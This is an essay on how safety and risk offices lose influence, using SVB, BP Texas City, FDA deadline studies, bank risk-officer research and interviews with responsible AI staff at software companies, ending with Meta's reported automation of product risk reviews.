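### A bank without a chief risk officer

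Many technology start-ups kept their money at Silicon Valley Bank, though the bank was not itself a technology firm. Its risk office had a job comparable to a safety office's. It was supposed to work out how much the bank could lose and object when the danger exceeded agreed limits. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. During 2022, US interest rates rose from near zero to more than 4 per cent.

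For most of that rise the bank had no chief risk officer. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April 2022 and left in October. Kim Olson took over in December and worked from New York, across the country from most of the other senior executives. The bank failed the following March, so Olson had about three months to learn the bank's risks and persuade colleagues to act on them.

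The Federal Reserve (2023) gave a broader explanation for the failure than the vacancy. It found that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage their risks, and that the Fed's own supervisors had underestimated the problems and then done too little about them. The bank had been breaching its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, well before the post fell vacant. In April 2022 it also changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in place, which reduced the measured risk even though the bank still held the same bonds.

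A chief risk officer with good standing might have challenged the new assumption, and the vacancy came at about the worst possible time. But managers had been tolerating breaches for five years, so the risk office probably already had little influence. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* could still change this assessment of the vacancy's importance. The Fed began this new investigation because the first was quick and limited in scope.

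### Nine plant managers at Texas City

Another case from outside the technology industry is BP's refinery in Texas City. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting one of its units overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) cites another inquiry's finding that the refinery had had nine plant managers since 1997, five of them between 2001 and 2003.

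In this case, most of the turnover was among managers above the safety office. The office had lost rank after BP merged with Amoco in 1999 and broke up Amoco's central safety organisation. Process safety staff, who work to prevent fires, explosions and leaks, no longer reported to the refinery's senior executives. They therefore had to persuade managers whom they seldom met and who would probably leave soon.

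Five managers in three years is an average of about seven months each. At BP's Lima refinery, the programme to prevent breakdowns raised costs before the benefits appeared. A plant manager who started the same programme at Texas City could have left after costs rose but before the pumps became more reliable, and a successor could have got the credit. BP's bonus scheme would have made this problem worse, since half of the bonus depended on cost and a tenth on safety. The safety part counted injuries to workers and did not measure the condition of the equipment.

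Weeks before the explosion at the Texas City refinery, its leaders asked a consulting firm why it was so hard to protect people there. "We have never seen an organization with such a history of leadership changes," the consultants replied. They thought the turnover had a particularly strong effect at this refinery.

The refinery had a procedure that could have caught some of these effects. Its process safety group oversaw formal reviews of 1,500 to 2,000 changes a year to find out whether they created new hazards. BP's policy also called for reviews of changes to staff and organisation, but when the refinery changed its leaders, managers generally only discussed the change. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the disaster would have been less likely if BP had reviewed how changes to personnel, policy and organisation could affect safety.

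That conclusion covers both budget cuts and changes of leader, but the evidence about budget cuts is stronger. Capital spending at the refinery fell by 84 per cent between 1992 and 2000, so the cuts began five years before the first of the nine managers took over. BP's own analysis in 2002 linked the state of the equipment to a decade of reduced maintenance. Individual managers did have some room to resist. When BP told its refineries in 1999 to cut costs by a quarter, the head of one refinery considered the cut unsafe and refused to make it in full, while Texas City came close to the target.

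### Measuring the effect of turnover

Accident reports can't separate the effect of turnover from that of other problems. Statistical studies can do this a little better, but most of them cover turnover among ordinary staff, and they measure results such as quality and errors instead of influence.

Nursing homes offer some of the best evidence, because government inspectors regularly count how often each home breaches care standards. Simply comparing homes with high and low turnover could mislead, since bad homes may drive nurses away. In *The Impact of Nurse Turnover on Quality of Care and Mortality in Nursing Homes* (2018), Antwi and Bowblis addressed this by using changes in turnover linked to the unemployment rate. Nurses are less likely to quit when other jobs are scarce, for reasons unrelated to how well their home is run. They estimated that a rise of ten percentage points in turnover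 led to 2.2 more breaches per inspection, an increase of 19 per cent. Without the correction, the estimate was only 1 per cent.

The true effect may be smaller than 19 per cent, because high unemployment also lets homes hire better nurses. That could improve care even if turnover stayed the same, and the method would wrongly attribute the improvement to lower turnover. But the gap between the two estimates is a good reason to distrust simple comparisons, which can hide harm as well as exaggerate it, for example if well-run homes have high turnover because they replace weak staff.

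Park and Shaw combined 300 correlations between turnover and performance in *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (2013). The average was −0.15, which means that turnover accounts for only about 2 per cent of the differences in performance between organisations. Resignations and layoffs were associated with worse performance (−0.15 and −0.17), but dismissals of individual employees had almost no association with performance (−0.01), presumably because organisations tend to dismiss poor performers. Twitter lost staff mostly through layoffs and resignations.

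There is less evidence about leaders. In *Administrator Turnover and the Quality of Care in Nursing Homes*, Castle (2001) surveyed 420 homes and found that those that changed their top manager more often had more residents with pressure ulcers and more on psychoactive drugs. This study is closer to the Texas City case than the research on nurses is, but it only compares homes, and those that were already bad may have been more likely to lose their managers.

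An experiment with airline pilots supports the idea that working relationships matter. Foushee, Lauber and colleagues (1986), in *Crew Factors in Flight Operations III*, put rested crews and crews who had just finished several days of flying through the same simulated flight. The tired crews performed better, probably because they had just been flying together, while many of the rested pilots had not. The experiment included few crews, and a cockpit crew shares a task more closely than a safety engineer and a product manager do.

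### Cause or symptom?

Safety staff whose advice nobody takes have a good reason to leave. If an office loses its influence in the spring, its head resigns in the summer and an accident happens in the autumn, the resignation will look like a cause of an accident that was already likely. The Twitter, Silicon Valley Bank and Texas City cases all fit this pattern to some degree, since the trouble began before at least some of the departures. It is also unclear whether the departures of safety leaders from AI developers added to the risk or only followed a loss of influence.

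Even when a resignation is a symptom of existing problems, it can cause further damage. Twitter's chiefs, whatever their reasons for resigning, left their committee with no members. One loss can also lead to more, as in the simulations of NASA's technical authority. But if executives were already ignoring an office, keeping its head would have achieved little unless they also began to listen.

New leaders can also improve things. In 2002 a new director took over the group of BP sites that included the Texas City refinery and called its equipment "in complete decline". The director ordered a study, which counted more than 80 leaks of flammable hydrocarbons in two years, warned of a major accident and recommended spending $235 million more on maintenance. The director was comparing the refinery with other places, whereas people who had watched the equipment slowly get worse had come to accept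 its condition.

But seeing the problem did not fix it. Shortly after the study, BP's head of refining in London announced that the business was in financial "crisis mode". The refinery spent some money on its docks, tanks and pipes, but did much less about the process units, one of which later exploded. The director stayed and became the refinery's top manager in 2004, giving it more stable leadership under someone who knew about the danger. BP's executives still ordered a further 25 per cent cut in capital spending for 2005.

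Keeping the same people for a long time has drawbacks too. In *The Effects of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Performance*, Katz (1982) studied 50 research and development teams at one company. Teams whose members had worked together for five years or more tended to perform worse than teams whose members had worked together for a few years. They also talked less with colleagues elsewhere in the company and with outside experts. Staff in a safety office that became isolated in this way would still remember old incidents but would hear less about new ones. The company did not assign people to teams at random, so the older teams may have performed worse because they had duller projects or members other teams did not want. If isolation was the reason, however, a long-serving head of safety could avoid much of the decline by spending more time with the people who build the products.

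## What can accident reports not show, and what do statistics add?

When a launch goes wrong, investigators can trace how a warning failed to reach the person who needed it, but they rarely examine successful launches that the same people rushed in the same way. Without comparing the two, nobody can tell how much a tight schedule or a weak safety office adds to the danger.

The night before NASA launched Challenger, engineers and managers made a version of this mistake by comparing only the flights with damaged O-rings. Damage had occurred in both warm and cold weather, so temperature didn't seem to matter. The Rogers Commission later included the undamaged flights and found that O-rings had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only a minority of the 20 warmer ones.

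### The launches nobody investigates

Suppose an industry has made 500 launches, ten of which ended in accidents. All of these counts are invented:

| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Rushed launch, weak safety office | 8 | 392 |
| Unhurried launch, strong safety office | 2 | 98 |

Eight out of ten accident reports might describe a rushed launch and a weak safety office even if neither made an accident more likely. This would happen if eight in ten of all launches had both, and 2 per cent of launches ended in an accident with or without them.

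If only the right-hand column changed, to 192 rushed launches and 298 unhurried ones, the ten accident reports could be identical. But rushed launches would fail 4 per cent of the time and unhurried ones 0.7 per cent, a sixfold difference.

Researchers often express a comparison like this as an odds ratio. The odds of an accident are the number of launches that had one divided by the number that didn't. With the changed counts, the odds are 8/192 for rushed launches and 2/298 for the others, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 6.2. A ratio of 1 would mean the odds were the same for both groups.

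For technology firms, the right-hand column is mostly unknown, because firms don't report which products they released in a hurry, against the advice of their safety staff, without hurting anyone. There may well be many such products.

### Knowing how it ended

Investigators also know the outcome, which makes an accident look more predictable than it was. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski gave people the same evidence about a city's flood risk. Some had to decide whether the city should pay for a precaution, and three-quarters of them thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Others were told that a flood had happened and asked whether the city had been negligent, and a majority said it had.

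An accident board has a similar problem. Its members know which warning came true, so that warning stands out from all the ones that didn't, even when they remind themselves of this effect.

"Culture" is an especially flexible explanation in hindsight. Investigators can say that it discouraged safety staff from speaking if they kept quiet, or that it discouraged managers from listening if the staff spoke and nobody acted. Because this explanation fits every accident, it can't be used to predict which organisation will have the next one.

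Evidence recorded before an accident is therefore worth more than evidence gathered afterwards. Boeing surveyed its certification unit two years before the first 737 MAX crash, and a review team warned about the shuttle's safety organisation four years before NASA lost Columbia. Neither group knew that an accident would follow. But Congress learned of the Boeing survey only because it was investigating two crashes, and other manufacturers may have had equally worrying survey results without a crash.

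### Drug approvals before a deadline

Researchers who study drug approvals can count the successes as well as the failures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews each new drug before a company may sell it, and records what happens afterwards. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund the reviewers, and in return the FDA has aimed to finish nine in ten reviews by a deadline. The deadline for most drugs was 12 months at first and later ten. It is six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

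FDA reviewers have more formal power than almost any safety office. They can keep a product off the market, and they don't work for the company that makes it. If deadlines affect their decisions, a veto and a separate employer are not enough to protect a safety office from schedule pressure.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

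Three FDA officials, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, disputed these results in a letter to the same journal and presented evidence that they were not robust. Withdrawals are rare, so an odds ratio can depend on a handful of drugs. For example, if companies withdrew five of 100 drugs approved near the deadline and two of 200 others, the odds ratio would be 5.2. If one of the five actually belonged in the other group, the ratio would fall to 2.8.

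Carpenter returned to the question with a longer sample and different co-authors in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). They first checked whether the deadlines had changed the timing of drug approvals. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. There was no such peak before the law.

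They then looked at the later safety record of 337 drugs. Those approved within two months of a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. If companies eventually withdrew 2 per cent of other drugs, the 6.92 estimate would mean they withdrew 12 per cent of those approved near a deadline, but the range would allow anything from 3 to 39 per cent.

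Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happens at the end of the review, when the FDA consults outside experts and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried about a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an expert committee than drugs reviewed without deadlines. A product team faces a similar problem when a late build leaves one week for safety testing, but in the FDA's case the drug is already finished and the reviewers are short of time to decide how doctors should use it.

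FDA staff offered a different explanation for later safety problems. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, found that the easily quantified information in a review generally did not predict these problems. The two exceptions were priority status and a boxed warning at approval. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that a drug with an initial boxed warning was nearly four times as likely to get another. Schick and colleagues concluded that reviewers might not be able to avoid most later safety problems with the data they have. If so, extra weeks of review would achieve little. But a reviewer's unease about a dosage is hard to quantify, and an extra week might have given the reviewer time to pursue it.

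*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) also supports Carpenter's side on the deadline, but it gives some reason to doubt that speed is to blame. It covered 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, of which 32 per cent later had a safety problem. Drugs approved near the deadline had such problems at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs. But drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had them at less than half the rate of the others.

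The simplest way to reconcile these figures is that reviewers approve plainly safe drugs quickly and argue about doubtful ones until the deadline. The doubtful drugs would then have more problems later even if nobody had rushed. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for a drug's priority status, its novelty and the company's experience, but had no measure of the reviewers' doubts.

Calendar deadlines partly avoid this problem, because they fall on the same date whether a drug is easy or hard to review. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals in the United States, Europe, China, Japan and South Korea. Regulators made nearly 19 per cent of their approvals in December, more than twice the share of an average month, although no formal target fell then. US approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals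 rose before the Lunar New Year. Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reported side effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year.

Cohen and colleagues also asked whether companies with risky drugs were timing their applications to get a lax December review. Among the US drugs whose review deadlines they could work out, those due in December had no more reported side effects than others, which counts against the idea. But this result also fits poorly with their own explanation. If December reviews are careless, drugs due in December should get careless reviews more often, and should therefore have shown at least some of the extra harm.

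None of these researchers could weigh the harm against the benefit of getting a good drug to patients sooner. Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they count reported deaths as if the drugs had caused them. Regulators also find it hard to take credit for rejecting a drug, as Cohen and colleagues point out, and safety offices have the same difficulty with the delays they cause.

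The rush before deadlines is well established. The extra safety problems have appeared in several data sets and are probably real, but their size is uncertain, and some may arise because doubtful drugs take longer to review.

### Risk officers in banks

While the drug studies measure pressure on the people who check, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured how much standing such people had at 72 large US banking groups. They gave each group a score for every year from 1994 to 2009, based on six items. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the bank's five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concerned the board committee responsible for risk: whether any of its independent directors had worked in finance, and whether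 it met more often than average.

Ellul and Yerramilli's main measure of danger was the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, which was typically 4.7 per cent. A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher had an average fall 5 to 13 per cent smaller the following year, or between 4.1 and 4.4 per cent instead of 4.7. Banks with high scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

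Having risk officers was not enough to prevent the worst banking crisis for decades. Only 40 per cent of the banks had one in 1994, but all had one by 2008, when the crisis was under way. Ellul and Yerramilli took seriously the possibility that banks appoint risk managers to satisfy regulators without giving the managers real power.

It is harder to show that powerful risk officers made banks safer, because a cautious bank may both avoid dangerous loans and pay its risk officer well. There is some evidence for this. Banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had lower scores afterwards and did not strengthen their controls any more than other banks did, which suggests that their attitude to risk was fixed.

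Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in other years to account for fixed attitudes to risk, and stronger risk offices were still linked with lower risk. But a new chief executive could change a bank's attitude and its risk office at the same time. To allow for that, they used the part of each bank's score that they could predict from changes at other banks of similar size after 1998, and the link remained. This makes a causal effect more likely but doesn't prove it, because banks of similar size may also have changed together in other ways.

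The study also examined the officer's relative pay separately from the quality of the board's oversight. Smaller share-price falls and fewer bad loans in the crisis were associated mainly with better board oversight, while higher profits were associated with better-paid risk officers. When each bank was compared with itself over the whole period, neither measure alone was significantly linked to the size of its worst share-price falls. So the study is better evidence for a combination of arrangements than for the standing of one officer.

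Ellul and Yerramilli chose their sample from the largest banks that existed at the end of 2007, so it could not include a bank that had collapsed in 2001.

### Safety climate and injuries

In factories and on building sites, injuries are common enough for researchers to compare them with what workers say about their managers. In *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance* (2006), Clarke combined earlier studies and found a correlation of −0.22 between safety climate and accidents. Workplaces where staff thought managers cared about safety tended to have fewer accidents, but climate accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in accidents. The correlation is still somewhat stronger than the average one between turnover and performance.

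Injuries can also lower safety climate scores, because a worker who has just seen a colleague lose a finger will probably rate managers poorly. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies that counted injuries before the survey from those that counted them afterwards. Past injuries predicted safety climate better than safety climate predicted later injuries. Of the parts of safety climate, workers' view of their managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably.

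These studies provide little evidence about disasters because they count injuries to workers, as BP's bonus scheme at Texas City did. A firm can reduce cuts and falls while its most dangerous equipment deteriorates.

### Time pressure on software testers

Most of the better studies that Kuutila and colleagues reviewed found lower software quality under time pressure. A controlled experiment avoids some of the problems of comparing real projects, because a project already in trouble may have both a tight schedule and bad software. In *Time Pressure* (2014), Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues had 54 people write test cases or look for faults in a list of software requirements, with or without time pressure, and collected 97 results.

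People under pressure got more done per hour. The gain was 1.28 standard deviations for writing test cases, which is very large, and 0.65 for checking requirements. The overall quality of their work did not fall significantly. These results agree with what Nan and colleagues found in real projects.

The result is a reason not to assume that any hurry makes checking worse. But an experiment this small could miss a modest loss of quality. Its participants also had a short, clearly defined task, and didn't have to notice that a test was missing from the plan or tell an impatient manager that they needed another week.

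### Do these results apply to software and AI?

The rush to make decisions before deadlines should also occur at technology firms, because it requires only people who dislike missing a deadline. It appears in several countries with different rules, and Cohen and colleagues cite similar surges in sales, patent decisions and government spending. If an AI developer sets a launch date, its reviewers will probably make a large share of their decisions just before it.

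Whether those decisions are worse depends on what the reviewers would do with more time. FDA reviewers work from clinical trials, under long-settled rules about what a trial must show, and they know how to use an extra month, such as by calling an expert committee or tightening the label. Standards for testing AI models are much less settled. An extra month might achieve less than it would at the FDA, because testers don't know what to look for, or more, because the builders' own checks are less reliable. We can't tell which is true from the drug odds ratios.

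The drug studies also depend on products that stay the same. A drug is the same molecule ten years after approval, so reports of its side effects accumulate until somebody notices. A software company may replace its product within months, before anyone has counted the harm. It can also correct some mistakes quickly, as Twitter did when it suspended its paid ticks after a day. For such faults, the drug studies probably overstate the lasting harm of a rushed launch. They don't overstate it when the company can't undo the damage, such as when someone has stolen its users' data or downloaded a dangerous model.

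The bank results depend on who bears the loss. When a bank takes a bad risk, its own shareholders lose money and the loss shows in its share price every day, so a risk officer can argue that caution protects the bank. If an AI model helps someone commit a crime, the developer may lose nothing. The bank study is therefore a reasonable guide to how influential safety staff might prevent outages, lawsuits and other losses to the firm, but a poor guide to how they might prevent harm to outsiders.

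Researchers would have trouble repeating any of this work on major AI launches because there are too few launches. Suppose rushing doubles the chance of a serious accident from 2 to 4 per cent. A researcher would need about 1,100 rushed launches and 1,100 unhurried ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The safety climate researchers could work with smaller samples because they counted ordinary injuries. Software firms have plenty of outages and minor faults to count, but a fall in these might not mean a lower risk of disaster either.

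## How do safety and ethics staff win or lose arguments in software companies?

Most disagreements between safety staff and builders never lead to an accident, so no investigator writes about them. Researchers have learned about those in software companies mainly by interviewing people who work on AI ethics, also called responsible AI. These staff look for harms such as a model that works badly for one ethnic group or a chatbot that produces abuse. Such harms are usually less sudden than a plane crash, but ethics staff, like other safety staff, have to ask someone else to change or delay a product.

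### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examined whether technology companies act on the ethical principles they publish. It draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and about 40 hours spent at talks, conferences and webinars. The study found decoupling, a gap between an organisation's stated policy and what it does or achieves. A company might promise to test its models for bias and never do it. Or it might run every test and release the same products it would have released anyway, which is harder to notice from outside.

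Most product teams were friendly to ethics staff until the staff's advice threatened a launch date. Product managers, who coordinate the engineers and designers working on a product, controlled the time and money needed for a test or a new dataset, and executives set the launch dates. A former engineer who had worked on ethics told Ali and colleagues that vice-presidents were sometimes unwilling to back the ethics team if doing so might delay another team's launch. Product teams also tended to ask for an ethics review late, often after training the model, when the only options left were a rushed fix or a delay.

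Companies judged their teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff could rarely show that their work improved these. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to find evidence that it would lose more money by leaving a product alone than by slowing it down. The intern never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company kept pursuing engagement.

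Frequent reorganisations were another barrier. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had already tried. Ethics staff had little formal authority and relied on people they knew, so they could lose influence in a reorganisation even if nobody left the company.

If a company has no required review and nobody has the right to stop a launch, someone has to choose to object and take a personal risk. Companies promote people for meeting dates and targets, so objecting may harm colleagues' careers as well as the objector's own. One interviewee had started the ethics work at his company but left because he expected to discover a serious problem around the time of a launch and have no protection if he reported it. Ali and colleagues found that taking this risk could be especially damaging for staff from marginalised backgrounds, who often felt they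 had to speak up. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020.

The researchers contacted more than 150 people, so at most one in six took part. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The sample may contain too many people with a grievance or leave out those with the most serious stories. Only four interviewees worked on machine learning without a focus on ethics, so nearly all the accounts come from one side of the argument. The observation took place at industry events, where the researchers could not see companies decide whether to launch anything.

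Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replied, and only one had. Six replies are far too few to generalise from, but they raise the possibility that ethics staff lose many arguments because product managers don't know they exist.

### What product managers think their job is

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. More than 120 mentioned that companies often gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Many described leaders pushing back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups tended to support the work even less than large firms did.

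The agreement between these papers is weaker evidence than it might seem from their number. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, with an average of 27 participants, and only two papers included a controlled experiment. If most researchers asked similar people similar questions, they would get similar answers. The papers are good evidence that ethics staff commonly feel overruled, but the number of papers does not measure how often it happens.

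For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs, all of whom used generative AI at work or built it into products. Engineers and ethics staff often think of product managers as gatekeepers who decide what ships, but the product managers mostly thought they were upholding standards set by their superiors. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team was handling the risks, and one spoke of "trusting my colleagues have already approved this". If the ethics staff are meanwhile waiting for the product manager to decide, the product can ship without anyone judging the risks.

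Product managers also had a personal reason not to look closely for problems. One told the researchers that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff".

In the survey, people reported more precautions when their organisation supported them. About 14 per cent had done adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The odds of having done it were 14 times as high for people whose company had a policy on generative AI, which could mean, for example, 23 per cent of people with a policy and 2 per cent of people without one. The policy may not have caused the testing, since a careful company would probably have both. Clear incentives were linked to audits and adversarial testing, but not significantly to protecting private data, which an employee can often do alone.

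Smith and colleagues also say that delaying a release needs support from management. This is plausible, but the survey's list of practices did not include delaying a release, so the evidence comes from the interviews. Many respondents worked in industries such as retail and manufacturing, and Google funded the research.

### From volunteers to release procedures

Ethics staff used to have even less formal support. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of them volunteered for responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. Some interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020.

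By 2023 some companies had much more elaborate arrangements. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 ethics professionals at eight companies between February and July 2023. At the companies with the most developed procedures, product teams had to document their tests and pass several reviews before a release. Some ethics staff had built measures of fairness into the software that engineers already used to compare versions of a product.

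These arrangements helped staff find problems, but staff had far less control over whether anyone fixed them. An applied scientist at a company with established guidelines and release procedures said the instructions for one major launch were that the product would ship in three months and "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

Measuring a problem takes little effort from a product team, but fixing it may use up engineers' time, remove a feature or delay the release. Many of the ethics staff admitted that they didn't know much about how product teams made their final decisions. They could analyze problems but often weren't there when those teams made decisions. The situation was nearly the reverse on Columbia's last flight, when safety staff attended the meetings but couldn't do their own analysis.

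Some of them did not want more power. The scientist who received those instructions still thought product managers should make the final decision, because they also had to consider a model's cost and its benefits to users. By contrast, participants in a conference workshop run by Rakova and colleagues wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to have a veto that no one could overrule. A veto would have helped the scientist, but spreading it so widely would let one mistaken objector stop a useful product.

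Rakova and colleagues interviewed people at different companies from those Ahlawat and colleagues studied, so comparing the two studies can't show exactly how much changed. Deng and colleagues found the same general shift towards dedicated jobs and routine tests in papers published since 2023. They also found that the work was still low priority and short-staffed, which suggests that companies have formalised it faster than they have given its staff influence.

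### Safety work and the safety of work

In research on older industries, *Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) defines safety work as activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as audits, forms and safety meetings. The safety of work is the prevention of injury. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is mainly a performance and that preventing injuries is only part of its purpose. A firm can therefore do a lot of safety work without reducing injuries.

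In their ethnography of safety professionals, Provan and colleagues found that line managers' objectives took priority over safety advice. A safety professional who can't change a manager's objectives can still complete an audit, so over time the job may come to consist of tasks that managers don't object to.

Provan and colleagues studied safety professionals at an energy company who had to work out whether they were advisers or instructors, and whether they should belong to the group they advised or be independent of it. Those who belong to the group probably find it easier to get a favour, but may find it harder to tell a friend to cancel a launch. Ethics staff in software companies have a similar difficulty. One told Ali and colleagues that she had to message engineers to get anything done, but couldn't do it too often.

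Paperwork can still change decisions. Some of the ethics staff in that study thought a checklist would do little by itself but could alert an expert to a product that needed a proper discussion. At some of the companies Ahlawat and colleagues studied, senior leaders read the release documents closely and questioned results that looked cherry-picked. A document is useful if someone with the power to delay the product reads it in time, and otherwise is mostly evidence that the company had a procedure.

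### What persuasion costs

When staff can't order a change, they have to persuade people. Their methods do work at times, but each gives something up.

Ethics staff had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage, because the team could still change direction easily. But early advice relies on guesses about a product that nobody can test yet, and a small office can't take part in every design. Someone who helped design a product may also be slower to find fault with it later. Staff also need to know what is coming to get involved early, and one manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams sometimes kept release dates secret even from the staff who were supposed to prepare for them.

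**Finding allies.** One member of a trust and safety team asked around to learn who had the most influence on a product team, then made sure those people were present when he showed his results. An ally can explain a problem in terms the team trusts. The drawback is that ethics staff end up working with the people who welcome them. Some of the staff Ali and colleagues interviewed stopped dealing with indifferent or hostile teams, though there is no reason to think those teams' products were safer.

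Another interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product". This approach works well when the same change helps both the company and the people at risk, such as making a chatbot invent fewer facts, which also makes it easier to sell. But it works badly when a harm affects only a small group of users or the harmful feature is popular. A manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a fix would seriously hurt the product and there was no legal risk in the near future, there was "virtually no way" to get it done.

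**Citing the law.** Legal risk was the most effective argument Ahlawat and colleagues heard about. One participant said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of executive disagreement. This seems to conflict with what Madigan and colleagues found, that workplace safety professionals achieve less by citing rules than by reasoned argument. Perhaps company lawyers succeed because they can point to a lawsuit or a fine, whereas a safety adviser may be citing a rule that the manager can waive.

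The law also changes what ethics staff work on. One participant's team worked on explaining AI decisions to users until it moved to legal compliance. The participant thought the new work served the company and its regulators more than the products' users. Harms that no law covers yet are likely to get less attention, and a new technology may cause many of them.

Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed would ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. The question makes a vague future harm easy to imagine, but it shifts attention from the harm to the company's embarrassment. It gives managers no reason to act if they think nobody will find out.

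Safety and ethics staff win arguments more easily during a crisis. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) repeats an observation that trust and safety teams are "most often born in a crisis". During elections and public scandals, ethics staff could make changes that product teams would normally resist. Some of these changes lasted, and one engineer's emergency measure for sensitive content grew into a broader project. But a team that gains influence mainly from crises can't do much until somebody is hurt, or nearly hurt.

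Ethics staff often agreed to spread their demands over several releases, so that the product could launch on time with only the most urgent changes. This is sensible for minor faults but riskier for serious ones, because the company will be busy with a new launch by the time the remaining fixes are due.

Quick fixes can also leave the cause of a problem unaddressed. One company added a list of blocked words shortly before public demonstrations of new products, and the list broke other systems. Blocking words that refer to particular groups can make a chatbot less offensive by preventing it from discussing those groups at all. A participant told Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams would choose this sort of "band-aid" nine times out of ten if responsible AI staff were not involved.

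A bargain may be better than a refusal that everyone ignores. In a dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests, while the product team considered answering them a selling point. The product team kept the feature but accepted stricter limits elsewhere. The ethics team had some influence on the product, although it lost the original argument.

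Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the software industry's practice of first releasing the simplest version of a product that works. Staff make real improvements, mostly where safety coincides with something the company already wants. They have the least influence when safety would cost the company a feature or a launch date and no regulator or journalist is watching. This description comes from the staff, who may blame a lost argument on the company's priorities when the product manager had a better case. Several participants said some faults in generative AI products were known before release and later made the news. Others thought companies had to release such products to learn how people would use them, and that waiting to fix every possible fault would be too cautious.

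### Meta's automated reviews

Automating risk reviews could remove many of these arguments at Meta. For years, teams of reviewers examined new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, harm to children and the spread of false or toxic content. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reported that, according to internal documents, the company would soon automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments.

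Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision would list the risks and the requirements for addressing them, and the team itself would check that it had met those requirements before launch. NPR also found that Meta was considering automated reviews for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

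Meta disputed this account. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, spoke of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" in an interview with IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff. The company said the changes were meant to help it handle growing demands from digital regulation and governance, and had nothing to do with replacing human reviews. Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk assessments* described the aim as speeding up the process, and reported that current and former employees feared AI would miss serious risks that a human team could have found.

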